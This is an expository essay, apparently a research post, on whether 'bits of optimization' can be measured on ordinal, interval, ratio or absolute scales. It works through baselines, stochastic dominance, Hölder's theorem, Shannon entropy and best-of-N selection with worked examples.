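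Demski would drop the artificial baseline and use the observer's honest beliefs. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as optimizing for a goal if, after learning his choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. Demski calls this *endorsement*. Endorsement is yes-or-no, but it seems to allow degrees. Alice rates Carol higher than Bob if she would still make the same choice as Carol after learning Bob's, but wouldn't still make the same choice as Bob after learning Carol's.

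Demski expected these ratings to be transitive, but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss. Yan reports the result wrongly 25% of the time, Zoe reports it wrongly 1% of the time, and Xavier reports only whether Zoe got it wrong. Alice always follows Yan over Xavier, whose report alone gives her no information about the coin, and she always follows Zoe over Yan. But she doesn't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because when Xavier reports a mistake she should guess the opposite of what Zoe said. So this way of avoiding the baseline doesn't even rank the optimizers.

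Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* accepts that there isn't always an objective baseline and that the right one depends on what you want to measure against. Its example is a rocket that carries samples to Earth from an imaginary planet. If the baseline spreads the samples evenly over all the space around the two planets, their arrival is astonishing. It is less surprising, and so counts for fewer bits, if we take for granted how much energy the fuel releases, and it counts for fewer still if we also assume that the samples follow some orbit from the launch site with that energy.

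### What a ranking alone can represent

If nobody can settle the baseline, we can still ask which comparisons hold for every baseline. We start with those that follow from the ranking alone.

The ranking has to be what Narens and Luce call a *weak ordering*, which means that it is transitive and that, of any two outcomes, one ranks at least as high as the other. Altair explains that every pair must be comparable because, to say how far up the ranking a process has pushed the world, we must know for every outcome whether the process got past it.

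The *ordinal representation theorem* covers any set of outcomes that is finite or that one could write out in an endless list. We can assign numbers *f*(*x*) to the outcomes so that

*x* ranks at least as high as *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*)

exactly when the ranking is a weak ordering. As with the ranked items in Rizza's example, any strictly increasing function of *f* works equally well, and the theorem adds that no other assignments do.

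On a continuum the theorem requires one more condition. There must be a countable set of outcomes, meaning one whose members can be listed, such that whenever *x* ranks above *y*, some member of the set lies between them or ties with one of them. Some rankings fail this condition. Suppose temperature and price can each take any value in a range, and a person ranks holidays by temperature, considering price only when two temperatures are exactly equal. If numbers represented this ranking, each temperature would need a separate interval of numbers for its different prices. Every interval contains a fraction, but there are more temperatures than fractions, so no such assignment of numbers exists. Therefore no baseline could produce scores that put all these holidays in the right order.

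The three results below follow from the definition of the ranking measure. They assume finitely many outcomes and a *full-support* baseline, which gives every outcome a positive probability. Without full support, a best outcome with probability zero would score infinitely many bits, and a middle-ranked outcome with probability zero would tie with the one ranked just above it.

### Certain outcomes

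When systems share a ranking and a baseline, and each brings about its outcome with certainty, their order is the same under every full-support baseline. If *x* ranks above *y*, the outcomes at least as good as *x* are only some of those at least as good as *y*, so their total probability is smaller and *x* has the higher score. The worst outcome always scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good.

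Nothing else about the scores is fixed, because any increasing sequence of numbers that starts at zero can be produced by some baseline. For example, if four outcomes have scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities of doing at least that well are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Subtracting each from the one before gives the probabilities of the first three outcomes, from worst to best, as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The remaining 1/8 goes to the best outcome. In general, if the scores are *s*₁ = 0 < *s*₂ < … < *s*ₙ, the baseline gives each outcome *i* below the best the probability 2^(−*s*ᵢ) − 2^(−*s*ᵢ₊₁) and the best outcome 2^(−*s*ₙ). These probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

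So numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, which Bagiński called a hack, amounts to choosing a baseline in which each step up the ranking halves the chance of doing at least that well.

The table compares a uniform baseline with a lopsided one.

| Outcome | Uniform baseline | Bits | Lopsided baseline | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.25 | 2 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.01 | 5.64 |
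| Third | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Worst | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ratios of scores and comparisons between gaps both depend on the baseline. The best outcome scores twice as much as the second under the uniform baseline, but only 1.18 times as much under the lopsided one. The gap between third and second is smaller than the gap between second and best under the uniform baseline (0.58 bits against 1), but much larger under the lopsided one (4.64 bits against 1). With the baseline open, the permissible transformations are all the strictly increasing functions that leave zero where it is, so the measure is an ordinal scale with its lowest value fixed at zero.

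The fixed bottom is of little use by itself, since it only marks the worst outcome on the list. Altair feels that the average state should perhaps score zero and the worst should score below it, and compares this to voltage, which is only meaningful as a difference between two points. The comparison works well when the baseline is known. When the baseline is open, only the sign of a difference in bits is meaningful, whereas voltage differences have definite sizes once we choose a unit.

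Even ranking two systems requires measuring both against the same baseline. The person in Berkeley and the person in the desert both end up with a taco, but one scores 1 bit and the other 10. If each system can have its own baseline, a system that reaches a worse outcome can score higher, so no comparison between their scores is meaningful.

### Uncertain outcomes

Most systems don't reach the same outcome every time. Suppose system A reaches the best or the third-best of the four outcomes, each with probability 0.5, while B reaches the second-best with probability 0.9 and the worst with probability 0.1. The uniform baseline gives A an expected score of 1.21 bits and B 0.90 bits. The lopsided baseline gives A 3.82 bits and B 5.08 bits, so the order reverses.

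To see when this can happen, think of the score as something a system collects step by step. It collects the gap between worst and third if it ends up at third or better, then the gap between third and second if it ends up at second or better, and so on. Its expected score is therefore

expected bits = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ + *g*₃*a*₃,

where each *g* is the size of a step and each *a* is the system's chance of getting at least that far. The baseline determines the steps and has no effect on the chances.

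| Level reached | A's chance | B's chance | Step, uniform | Step, lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third or better | 1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Second or better | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 4.64 |
| Best | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A is ahead at two levels and B at one, and the lopsided baseline makes B's level count for more. If A were at least as likely as B to reach each level, a condition economists call *stochastic dominance*, A would score at least as high whatever the steps were. If A falls behind at even one level, some baseline puts B ahead. Such a baseline gives almost all the probability to the outcome just below that level and almost all of the remainder to the best outcome, which makes the step at that level enormous and the others tiny. So A scores at least as high as B under every baseline exactly when A stochastically dominates B.

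People who disagree about the baseline can therefore sometimes still agree on a comparison. Suppose one chess program wins 60% of its games, draws 30% and loses 10%, while another wins 50%, draws 35% and loses 15%. The first wins more often and also avoids losing more often (90% against 85%), so it has more expected bits under every baseline.

Dominance also supports limited ratio claims. The first program is 1.2 times as likely as the second to win and about 1.06 times as likely to avoid losing. Its expected score is a weighted sum of those two chances, so it must be between about 1.06 and 1.2 times the second program's, whatever the baseline. A pass-or-fail task has only one step, so the ratio of expected scores is just the ratio of success rates and doesn't depend on the baseline. A robot that always tidies the room has twice the expected bits of one that succeeds half the time, whether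 the scores are 11 and 5.5 or 2 and 1. These claims rely on giving the worst outcome a score of zero. If doing nothing scored zero instead, the ratio would depend on the baseline again.

When neither system dominates, we may still be able to rank them without knowing the baseline exactly. In the example with A and B, B is ahead only if the middle step is larger than the sum of 0.25 times the bottom step and 1.25 times the top step. Two people could therefore disagree about all the probabilities and still agree that A is ahead.

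### Different rankings

Now suppose the systems have different goals. One customer wants a taco and gets it, while another wants a taco with a cold drink and gets both. Every outcome that would satisfy the second customer would also satisfy the first, so the second's target lies inside the first's. The smaller target can't be more probable than the larger one, so the second customer scores at least as high under every baseline. If the second customer had got only a taco, the two targets would have been the same, and so would the scores.

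A third person wants to spend the evening watching television at home, and does. This target neither contains the others nor lies inside them. If the baseline makes an evening at home without a taco almost certain, the television watcher scores almost no bits and the taco eaters score many. A baseline that makes tacos almost certain and television rare reverses this.

An outcome is *good enough* for a system if the system ranks it at least as high as the one the system reached. When both systems are certain to reach their outcomes, A scores at least as high as B under every baseline if and only if every outcome good enough for A is also good enough for B. If some outcome is good enough for A but not for B, a baseline that puts nearly all its probability on that outcome brings A's score close to zero and makes B's large.

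Two systems with the same ranking always pass this test in one direction or the other, because one system's set of good-enough outcomes contains the other's. Systems with different rankings rarely pass. If each set were a random selection from 20 outcomes, one would contain the other less than 1% of the time. Real goals aren't random, and many people want similar things, but there is no reason to expect a chess program's set to contain a protein-folding program's, or the reverse. Comparing their bits requires a baseline that covers both games and proteins, and either program can have more bits depending on the baseline chosen.

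### Is a ranking enough to compare agents?

Bagiński argued that even when agents share a ranking, the ranking alone doesn't settle which one does better. Suppose nothing random happens, and each agent moves the world through a series of states. We must then pick a moment to compare them. If the process never ends, we could wait until each agent settles down, but we would have to choose a test for settling down. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would rule out many agents we want to describe, because they accept a temporary loss for a later gain.

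When outcomes are random, Bagiński sees no way to compare agents from the ranking of states alone. In his example, which is almost the same as the one with A and B, one agent has even chances of the best and third-best states, and the other has a 99% chance of the second-best and a 1% chance of the fourth-best. Using a baseline to convert the ranking into bits makes the comparison possible. But then the best agent is the one with the highest expected total of some number, as in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to maximize a numerical reward. Altair's counterfactual optimization doesn't change this, since the quantities it subtracts are the same for every agent. Bagiński asks why we should define optimization by a ranking if we have to turn the ranking into numbers before we can use it.

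Altair replied that there is never a need to add up a series of states, because the earlier states no longer matter once we know how good the later one is. If an agent cares about having seen something, its memory is part of the later state, so the ranking can take it into account. This answers the objection about adding up but leaves open which later state to use. Altair leaves gambles to the theory of agents and has worked only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so the question of how often something happens doesn't arise.

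Both are partly right, but the argument about randomness is too strong if it covers all pairs of agents. The two chess programs can be compared without more information, but Bagiński's two agents can't, because neither dominates the other. A ranking can order some uncertain agents, though not others, without a utility function or an agreed baseline.

Bagiński, crediting Altair, leaves for future research the question of when a ranking of states also ranks whole series of states. The same reasoning partly answers it. If one agent's state is at least as good as another's at every moment, the first agent scores at least as high for any choice of moment, baseline or weighting of early moments against late ones. If the two series cross, these choices matter. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* sketches one system that improves steadily and another that gets worse for a while, as if it were investing,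 before overtaking the first. Which system ranks higher depends on whether they are compared before or after that point.

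## Do bits of optimization add up like lengths?

Once people agree on a baseline and a ranking, every outcome has a definite number of bits. It is less clear that a system that achieves 20 bits has done twice as much as one that achieves 10. A 20-metre rod is twice as long as a 10-metre rod in the sense that it matches two 10-metre rods laid end to end, which anyone can check by comparing the rods directly. If achievements can be combined in a way that makes their bits add, then 20 bits is twice 10 bits in the same sense. The obvious candidate is to treat two unrelated tasks as one.

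### Hölder's theorem

A quantity is *extensive* if its order and its joining operation behave like those of length. Narens and Luce give six conditions that closely follow the ones Hölder used in 1901. For rods they are:

1. Order: "at least as long as" is transitive, and of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.
2. Monotonicity: if *x* is at least as long as *y*, and *w* at least as long as *z*, then *x* joined to *w* is at least as long as *y* joined to *z*.
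3. Associativity: joining *x* to the pair *y* and *z* gives the same length as joining the pair *x* and *y* to *z*.
4. Positivity: two joined rods are longer than either of them alone.
5. Solvability: if *x* is longer than *y*, some rod is short enough to fit into the gap.
6. The Archimedean condition: enough copies of any rod, however short, exceed any other rod.

Hölder's theorem states that if all six conditions hold, we can give every rod a positive number so that longer rods get larger numbers and a joined rod gets the sum of its parts. Any two such assignments differ only by a constant factor, so length is on a ratio scale.

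In the proof, Suppes and Zinnes pick any rod *e* as the unit and collect the fractions *m*/*n* for which *n* copies of a rod *a* are no longer than *m* copies of *e*. For example, if three copies of *a* are no longer than eight of *e*, then *a* is at most 8/3 units long. The length of *a* is the largest number that exceeds none of these fractions.

To see why only the unit is free, suppose a second assignment also respects order and joining, and rescale it so that it too gives *e* the number 1. If its number for *a* were smaller than the first assignment's, some fraction *m*/*n* would lie between the two numbers. Since *m*/*n* is below the first number, *n* copies of *a* would be longer than *m* copies of *e*. But since *m*/*n* is above the second number, the second assignment would give the *n* copies of *a* the smaller total, so it would not respect order. The same argument rules out a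 larger number.

Five of the six conditions are necessary, because numbers that add cannot represent a structure that breaks any of them. The sixth, solvability, is not necessary and only guarantees a large enough supply of rods. We can therefore test whether bits add by looking for a way of joining tasks that satisfies the five necessary conditions.

### Two tasks side by side

Armstrong claims that bits of optimization do add. If a system hits a quarter of the possibilities in one process, for 2 bits, and an eighth in another, for 3 bits, it hits 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 of the combined possibilities, for 5 bits. He requires that the processes be independent of each other and also independent in the system's own utility.

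Adding the bits is correct if a combined outcome counts as at least as good only when it is at least as good on both tasks. If a random outcome is at least as good as *x* on the first task with probability *P*(*x*), and at least as good as *y* on the second with probability *P*(*y*), it is at least as good on both with probability *P*(*x*)*P*(*y*). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

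On this reading, Hölder's conditions hold with two small provisos. The product of several probabilities doesn't depend on how they are grouped, multiplication preserves their order, and enough repetitions of a 0.1-bit task exceed any finite score. Positivity holds if we exclude achievements worth zero bits, as we exclude rods with no length. Solvability requires a supply of very easy tasks. To fill the gap between 2.99 and 3 bits, for example, we need a task at which chance succeeds at least 99.3% of the time. Bits therefore form a ratio scale here, and "20 bits is twice 10 bits" means that a 20-bit achievement is exactly as improbable as two independent 10-bit achievements together.

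Whether bits add depends on whether the tasks are independent in the baseline. If one wire controls two switches, setting either correctly scores 1 bit, and setting both correctly also scores only 1 bit. The joint score can also exceed the sum of the separate scores. Suppose two projects compete for the same fuel, so that by chance each would succeed half the time but both together only one time in eight. Completing both scores 3 bits, although each alone scores 1. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests measuring the discrepancy by the logarithm of the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities. It is 1 bit for the switches, −1 bit for the projects and zero for independent tasks.

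### When one ranking covers both tasks

"At least as good on both" leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. In two copies of the eight-state example, it doesn't rank X7 on the first and X0 on the second against X3 on both. The ranking measure requires every such pair to be ranked. A system that optimizes for both tasks also has to rank such outcomes whenever it can do better on one task only by doing worse on the other.

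Suppose, then, that the joint ranking is complete and respects both tasks, so that doing at least as well on each means doing at least as well overall. Every combined outcome that is at least as good on both tasks still counts as good enough. Others may now count too, because a better result on one task can make up for a worse one on the other. The probability of doing this well by chance is therefore at least *P*(*x*)*P*(*y*), and so

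joint bits ≤ bits of *x* + bits of *y*.

If each task has at least two levels and every outcome has a positive probability, no complete ranking can make this an equality everywhere. The ranking has to compare the combination "good on the first task, bad on the second" with the reverse and put one at least as high as the other. When the lower or tied combination is scored, the other counts as good enough, even though it is worse on one of the tasks. This raises the probability of doing at least as well, so the lower or tied combination scores less than the sum of its parts.

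The table applies three complete rankings to two copies of the eight-state example, which have 64 equally likely combinations.

| Results on the two tasks | Sum of separate bits | Utilities added | First task decides, second breaks ties | Worse result decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X7 and X7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| X6 and X6 | 4 | 3.42 | 2.68 | 4 |
| X7 and X0 | 3 | 0.83 | 3 | 0 |
| X0 and X7 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

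Adding utilities is the most natural way for a system to treat two tasks as independent, so it is a fair test of Armstrong's second condition. X6 on both tasks gives a total utility of 12. Six of the 64 combinations total at least 12, and log₂(64/6) is 3.42 bits instead of 4. X7 on one task and X0 on the other give a total of 7. Thirty-six combinations total at least 7, which gives 0.83 bits. X7 alone gives 3 bits, so adding a second task on which the system does as badly as possible lowers the measure by more than 2 bits. This violates positivity, so no additive representation is possible.

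Monotonicity also fails when we mix different kinds of task. Suppose a pass-or-fail task has a one-in-eight chance of being passed at random, with a utility of 7 for passing and 0 for failing. A pass scores 3 bits, the same as X7. But if we join each of them to X0 on an eight-state task, the pass gives 2.09 bits and X7 gives 0.83. If bits added up like lengths, these results would be equal, because swapping a rod for another of the same length doesn't change the combined length.

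Adding utilities across tasks also makes the score depend on the distances between utilities, which the ranking measure ignores. Raising the utility of X7 from 7 to ten trillion changes no score on a single task, but with two tasks it lowers the score for getting X6 on both from 3.42 bits to 2, because every combination that includes X7 now has a higher total utility.

Bits become approximately additive when there are very many tasks. If a system reaches X6 on every copy of the task and we add the original utilities, the joint score per copy falls from 2 bits for one copy to 1.71 for two and 1.25 for ten, and approaches about 1.01 as the number of copies grows. Doubling a large collection of tasks therefore nearly doubles the bits, but each task adds only about half as many bits as the single-task score suggests.

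So Armstrong's claim holds when we count bits task by task, but it doesn't generally hold for a system with one overall goal, which is the case the ranking measure was designed for.

### One stage after another

*Optimisation Measures*, the 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, notes that it would be natural to require scores to add over independent events, as information does, but leaves the exact requirement for later work. It also mentions that scores could instead add over successive stages of optimization. If the world moves from one distribution of outcomes to a second and then to a third, the score for the whole change would be the sum of the scores for the two steps.

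The expected ranking measure is not additive if the baseline for each step is the distribution that step started from. If the system does nothing for two steps, all three distributions are the same. In the eight-state example, each step then scores 1.09 bits and so does the whole change, although the two steps sum to 2.18 bits.

If we keep the original baseline and count only the *increase* in bits, the steps do add. Moving from X3 to X5 gains 0.74 bits, moving on to X7 gains another 1.58, and the total is the 2.32 bits between X3 and X7. But this is true of any numbers, since the middle one always cancels. We could square every score and the gains would still add up. To establish a scale, we would need an independent way to tell that a step low in the ranking equals a step higher up, as we can tell that two stretches of a ruler are equal by laying the same rod along both.

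### Total and average

Even where bits add, the sum may not measure a system's strength. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a machine that solves a small puzzle with eight states. It always reaches the best state, which counts as 3 bits of optimization. If the machine solves the puzzle twice, there are 64 possible pairs of final states and it reaches the single best pair, which counts as 6 bits. But using the machine a second time surely doesn't make it twice as strong.

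The commenter's remedy is to separate the optimization a system has *exerted* from its *power*. The optimization exerted is the number of bits the system actually produces, which adds up over puzzles, while its power is the expected number of bits per attempt. A second machine that reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once has exerted 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or about 2.33 per attempt. If it would reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, its power is 2.9999 bits, and those three attempts were unlucky.

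The commenter wasn't sure whether expected bits add over independent tasks. They do if we measure the bits for each task separately, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds even if the system's successes depend on each other, as long as the baseline treats the tasks as independent. If we instead use a complete joint ranking, the expected total is at most the sum of the expected bits for each task.

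The observer partly decides what counts as one attempt. Yudkowsky remarks in the same post that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, only had to optimize once, to create the program, while the program has to optimize every game anew. The commenter finds it odd to say that Deep Blue grows more powerful the more it plays, but not odd to say this of a person, because each game is a part of the world that the person is trying to shape over a lifetime. But running a copy of someone's brain on the same universe a hundred times shouldn't make that person a hundred times as powerful.

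Total bits and average bits can both support ratios, but the ratios mean different things. A system with 6,000 total bits has exerted twice as much optimization as one with 3,000, but it may just have worked twice as long. To compare their strength, we need the average, and averages don't add up like lengths. If two batches of puzzles each average 3 bits, the two batches together also average 3 bits.

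### Why averaging gives an interval scale

Mixing gases is the standard physical example of an operation that averages. Equal amounts of the same gas at 10 and 30 degrees Celsius mix to 20 degrees. In Fahrenheit, 50 and 86 degrees mix to 68, which is the same temperature. Averaging still works when the zero point changes because adding a constant to both temperatures adds the same constant to their mean. Sums don't stay consistent in this way. The Celsius readings add to 40, which is 104 in Fahrenheit, but the Fahrenheit readings add to 136.

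Averaging breaks three of Hölder's conditions. The mixture is never hotter than both of its ingredients, so positivity fails. Mixing any number of equally warm samples leaves the temperature where it was, so the Archimedean condition fails too. Grouping also matters, since averaging 0 and 0 and then averaging the result with 8 gives 4, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 8 gives 2. In 1959, as Narens and Luce recount, Johann Pfanzagl replaced associativity with a weaker condition called *bisymmetry*. Writing ∘ for the operation, it requires

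(*x* ∘ *y*) ∘ (*u* ∘ *v*) = (*x* ∘ *u*) ∘ (*y* ∘ *v*).

In other words, if we mix four gases in two rounds, we can swap the middle two without changing the result. If the operation also respects an order and meets some technical conditions, we can assign numbers so that the number for *x* ∘ *y* is *a* times the number for *x*, plus *b* times the number for *y*, plus a constant *c*. If mixing a thing with itself leaves it unchanged, then *c* is zero and the weights *a* and *b* sum to 1. The operation is then a weighted mean, and we can choose both the zero and the unit of the scale freely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from an operation of this type, with probabilities as the weights.

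*Measurement representations of ordered, relational structures with archimedean ordered translations* (Luce, 1988) cites a theorem that rules out mixtures of the two types of operation in homogeneous structures, where no element stands out from the others. In such a structure, combining an element with itself either always gives more, always gives the same or always gives less.

If averages were all we could observe about systems, their bits would therefore be on an interval scale. We could put the zero at the worst outcome or at doing nothing, so "twice as powerful" would have no fixed meaning. Totals fix the zero at the worst outcome, but only if we also require equally improbable achievements to score the same. Suppose we subtract from each task the 1.09 bits that doing nothing earns in the eight-state example. Joint scores still add, because doing nothing on two tasks earns 2.18 bits,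 which is also the total we subtract. But X7 on one task now scores 1.91, while X4 and X6 on two tasks score 0.82 together, even though both achievements were worth 3 bits before the subtraction and are equally improbable.

### Does the logarithm make bits a ratio scale?

It is tempting to give the credit for all this to the logarithm. What we actually assumed is that scores add when probabilities multiply, and the logarithm follows. Let *s*(*p*) be the score for doing something that chance does with probability *p*, with smaller probabilities scoring higher, and require

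*s*(*pq*) = *s*(*p*) + *s*(*q*).

Let *h*(*t*) be the score of probability 2^(−*t*). The requirement becomes *h*(*t* + *u*) = *h*(*t*) + *h*(*u*), which is Cauchy's equation. It follows that *h*(2) is twice *h*(1), *h*(1/2) is half of *h*(1), and in general *h*(*m*/*n*) is *m*/*n* times *h*(1). Since *h* never decreases, its value at any other number must lie between its values at the fractions above and below, and only one value does. So *h*(*t*) = *kt*, and the score is −*k* log₂ *p*, where the positive constant *k* is the choice of unit. The same argument proves the uniqueness of length.

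Without the additivity requirement, the logarithm has no special status. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) noted that when all messages are equally likely, the number of possible messages, or any increasing function of it, can serve as a measure of information. He preferred the logarithm for three reasons. Engineering quantities such as time and the number of relays tend to vary in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Adding one relay, for example, doubles the number of possible states. The logarithm also fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and it simplifies the mathematics.

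For unequal probabilities, Shannon derived a formula from three axioms. The measure *H* should change continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when a choice is split into two stages. For example, a choice among options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to a coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin toss has 1 bit, and the second choice has 0.918 bits but counts for half because it occurs only half the time, so the total is 1.459 bits. The only formula that satisfies the three axioms is *H* = −*K* Σ *p* log *p*, known as *entropy*, where *K* again sets the unit.

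The joint entropy of two events is also at most the sum of their separate entropies, but it falls short only when the events are dependent. The analogy with information fails because a joint optimization score also depends on how the goal ranks combined outcomes. In the eight-state example, the tasks are independent, but the joint score still falls short because the ranking lets a good result on one task make up for a bad result on the other.

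A distinction from Suppes and Zinnes helps interpret the free constant *k*. They call a measurement *derived* if it depends on other measurements instead of directly on observations, and they define its scale type in two senses. The narrow sense covers only the changes to the derived measurement that are still possible when the underlying numbers are fixed. The wide sense also allows permissible changes to the underlying numbers. Density, for example, is on an absolute scale in the narrow sense and on a ratio scale in the wide sense.

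Bits are calculated from a probability, which has no arbitrary unit. If we define them by the formula −log₂ *P*, they are on an absolute scale in both senses. If we require only that scores add when probabilities multiply, they are on a ratio scale in the narrow sense, because we can still choose the unit. But that choice changes only the number we assign to each probability, and the probability itself stays fixed.

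Baseline probabilities also add, and this fixes the unit. In the eight-state example, the target for X6 consists of two equally likely outcomes, X6 and X7, so it is twice as probable as the target for X7 alone. Doubling every score would preserve sums over independent tasks, but it would change the scores of X6 and X7 from 2 and 3 to 4 and 6. These correspond to probabilities of 1/16 and 1/64, which would make the target for X6 four times as probable as the target for X7. More generally, if an event and its complement are equally likely, each must have a probability of 1/2, and multiplying the scores by anything other than 1 would change that probability. We can still quote scores in other units, just as we can count eggs in dozens.

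"Twice as many bits" is still meaningful, because an absolute scale supports every ratio claim that a ratio scale does. The claim gets its meaning from the probabilities and from combining independent tasks, since taking a logarithm adds no new fact about the system.

### The ceiling on a single task

A best possible outcome also causes a problem, since it limits how high a score can go. X6 scores 2 bits, but no outcome in the eight-state example scores 4, because the best outcome scores 3. Commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes a program that provably plays perfect checkers from the usual starting position as the most powerful optimizer possible for that game. No system can score twice as much as that program at checkers. Optimization scores therefore lack the symmetry that stretches every length by the same factor, because stretching the top score would take it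 past the maximum.

For a single task with a best outcome, the bound rules out homogeneity, as it does for probability, so the theorem that allows so few scale types doesn't apply. Luce wrote in 1988 that bounded structures were still poorly understood. His other examples were relativistic velocity and, presumably, sensations such as loudness.

A bound doesn't rule out measurement. Narens and Luce describe versions of Hölder's theorem in which the joining operation exists only for some pairs. For example, real balances collapse under very heavy loads, and we can add the probabilities of two events only if they exclude each other. The bound is easier to avoid in optimization, because a program that plays two independent games perfectly can score more than it could on either one. But exceeding the maximum score for one task requires adding tasks, so the rule for combining them matters again.

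### How information earned its unit

A follower of Norman Campbell will say that this settles the matter, and that bits are extensive exactly where some joining operation behaves like addition. A defender of bits can reply that scientists accepted information on other grounds. Shannon wrote that the theorem deriving entropy from axioms was in no way necessary for the theory and served mainly to make the definitions plausible, and that the "real justification" of the definitions would lie in their implications.

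A theorem about coding gives ratios of bits a physical meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's preference for logarithms. If a source produces *H* bits per symbol and a channel can carry *C* bits per second, a suitable code can send symbols at an average rate arbitrarily close to *C*/*H* per second, and no code can exceed that rate. On a channel that carries 10 bits per second, a source with four equally likely letters (2 bits each) can send up to 5 letters per second, and a source with sixteen (4 bits each) can send up to 2.5. Doubling the bits per letter therefore doubles the time needed to send each letter.

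Later authors treated the axioms and the coding theorems separately. In *Definition of Entropy by Means of a Coding Problem* (1965), the mathematician L. L. Campbell observed that the axiomatic characterizations had little apparent connection with coding, and defined a generalized entropy directly from a coding problem. With further assumptions it becomes Shannon's entropy or a related family. Measures of information used outside communication need some other justification. Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, looked to games and experiments, and argued that some generalized measures may be useful and others not.

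For optimization, the question is whether any resource yields a fixed number of bits per unit. Observation does not, since dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, found that a single bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization. Imagine a machine that sets a million switches correctly if you call a hidden coin toss correctly, and at random if you don't. Only setting every switch correctly counts as success, and in the baseline nobody operates the machine, so the switches are random. Guessing the toss then gives you about half a million bits on average, and looking at the coin first raises that to a million. With more switches, the same look would add more bits.

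Messages are a better candidate. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same long list of outcomes, drawn at random from the baseline, and the receiver brings about whichever outcome the sender names. If one outcome in 1,024 is good enough, the first good one will usually be in the first few thousand entries, and giving its position takes roughly 10 bits. A 20-bit target takes roughly 20 bits. Twice as many bits of optimization therefore require a message about twice as long, and the lengths add when the sender specifies good outcomes for two independent tasks separately.

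This makes "twice" meaningful, but only as a statement about targets. The message is the same length whether the sender found the good entry by clever reasoning or by checking the list from the top. If the two people share a language instead of a random list, the short message "turn every switch on" is enough to specify the settings of a million switches. A measure of the work of *finding* a good outcome would tell us more about the system, and the simplest such measure is the number of random tries needed to do as well.

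## Does picking the best of many tries give a ratio scale?

Counting how many random tries it takes to match a system requires only a baseline to draw from and a ranking to choose by. *Best-of-N selection* draws *N* outcomes from the baseline distribution and keeps the best. When developers use it with a language model, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, keeping the best of 64 answers worked better than training the model by reinforcement learning.

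### Rounds of selection

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one draw from the baseline is no better than *x*. The best of *N* draws is no better than *x* exactly when every draw is no better than *x*, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. In the eight-state example, a single draw has a 7/8 chance of missing X7, so best-of-16 misses it with probability (7/8)^16, or about 12%.

Now run best-of-*N* selection *M* times and keep the best of the *M* winners. The chance that this final winner is no better than *x* is

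(*F*(*x*)^*N*)^*M* = *F*(*x*)^(*NM*),

so the result is exactly best-of-*NM*. This makes sense, because *M* rounds of *N* draws are *NM* draws, and the best of the winners is the best of all of them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *NM* = log *N* + log *M*. In bits, best-of-16 scores 4 and best-of-256 scores 8, and choosing among 16 winners of best-of-16 gives best-of-256.

Both rounds of selection take place within one task and use the same ranking. This avoids the earlier problem, in which bits of the ranking measure stopped adding when one ranking had to cover two tasks.

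Hölder's theorem also requires a scale with no gaps, but there is nothing between best-of-1 and best-of-2. We can fill the gap by raising *F* to any positive power *t*, including fractions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this extension for powers of 1 and above, and remarks that it may not be obvious how to sample from it. We can still interpret the distributions by taking the best of several draws from them. The best of two draws from "best-of-1.5" is as good as best-of-3. The best of two draws from "best-of-½" is only as good as one draw from the baseline, so best-of-½ is worse than random.

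Two powers above 1 can be joined by using one to select among the other's winners. A higher power has a better chance of reaching every level of the ranking, so the order is clear. Joining multiplies the powers, which respects the order and doesn't depend on grouping. It always improves the result, and the smaller of any two powers can be joined with some third power to equal the larger. Joining about 1,400 copies of best-of-1.01 is enough to exceed best-of-a-million. Hölder's conditions therefore hold, and the only additive scores are the logarithm of the power in some unit. So with the baseline fixed, log *N* is a ratio scale. Its zero is a random draw, because choosing from one candidate changes nothing, and systems that do worse than random get negative scores.

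### Pooling draws

Another natural way to combine selections is to pool them. If two people each keep the best of 16 draws and you take the better of their two results, you have the best of 32 draws. Pooling also satisfies Hölder's conditions, but the score that adds under pooling is *N* itself, the number of draws.

Doubling best-of-16 therefore gives best-of-32 if we pool the draws and best-of-256 if we select among winners. Both answers are correct. Pooling corresponds to the amount of computing, since 32 draws take twice as much as 16. Selecting among winners corresponds to one optimizer working on the output of another. Only *N* both adds when we pool and multiplies when we select among winners, and it is on an absolute scale. Norman Campbell's test is whether a physical operation behaves like addition, and this example confirms that the test can have more than one answer for the same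 things.

### Moving the baseline

Suppose a company trains a language model to imitate its own best-of-4 answers, then uses the trained model as the baseline. If the imitation is perfect, the best of 16 answers from the old model is equivalent to the best of 4 from the new one, and the best of 256 is equivalent to the best of 64. Their scores therefore fall from 4 and 8 bits to 2 and 6 bits. The difference is still 4 bits, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

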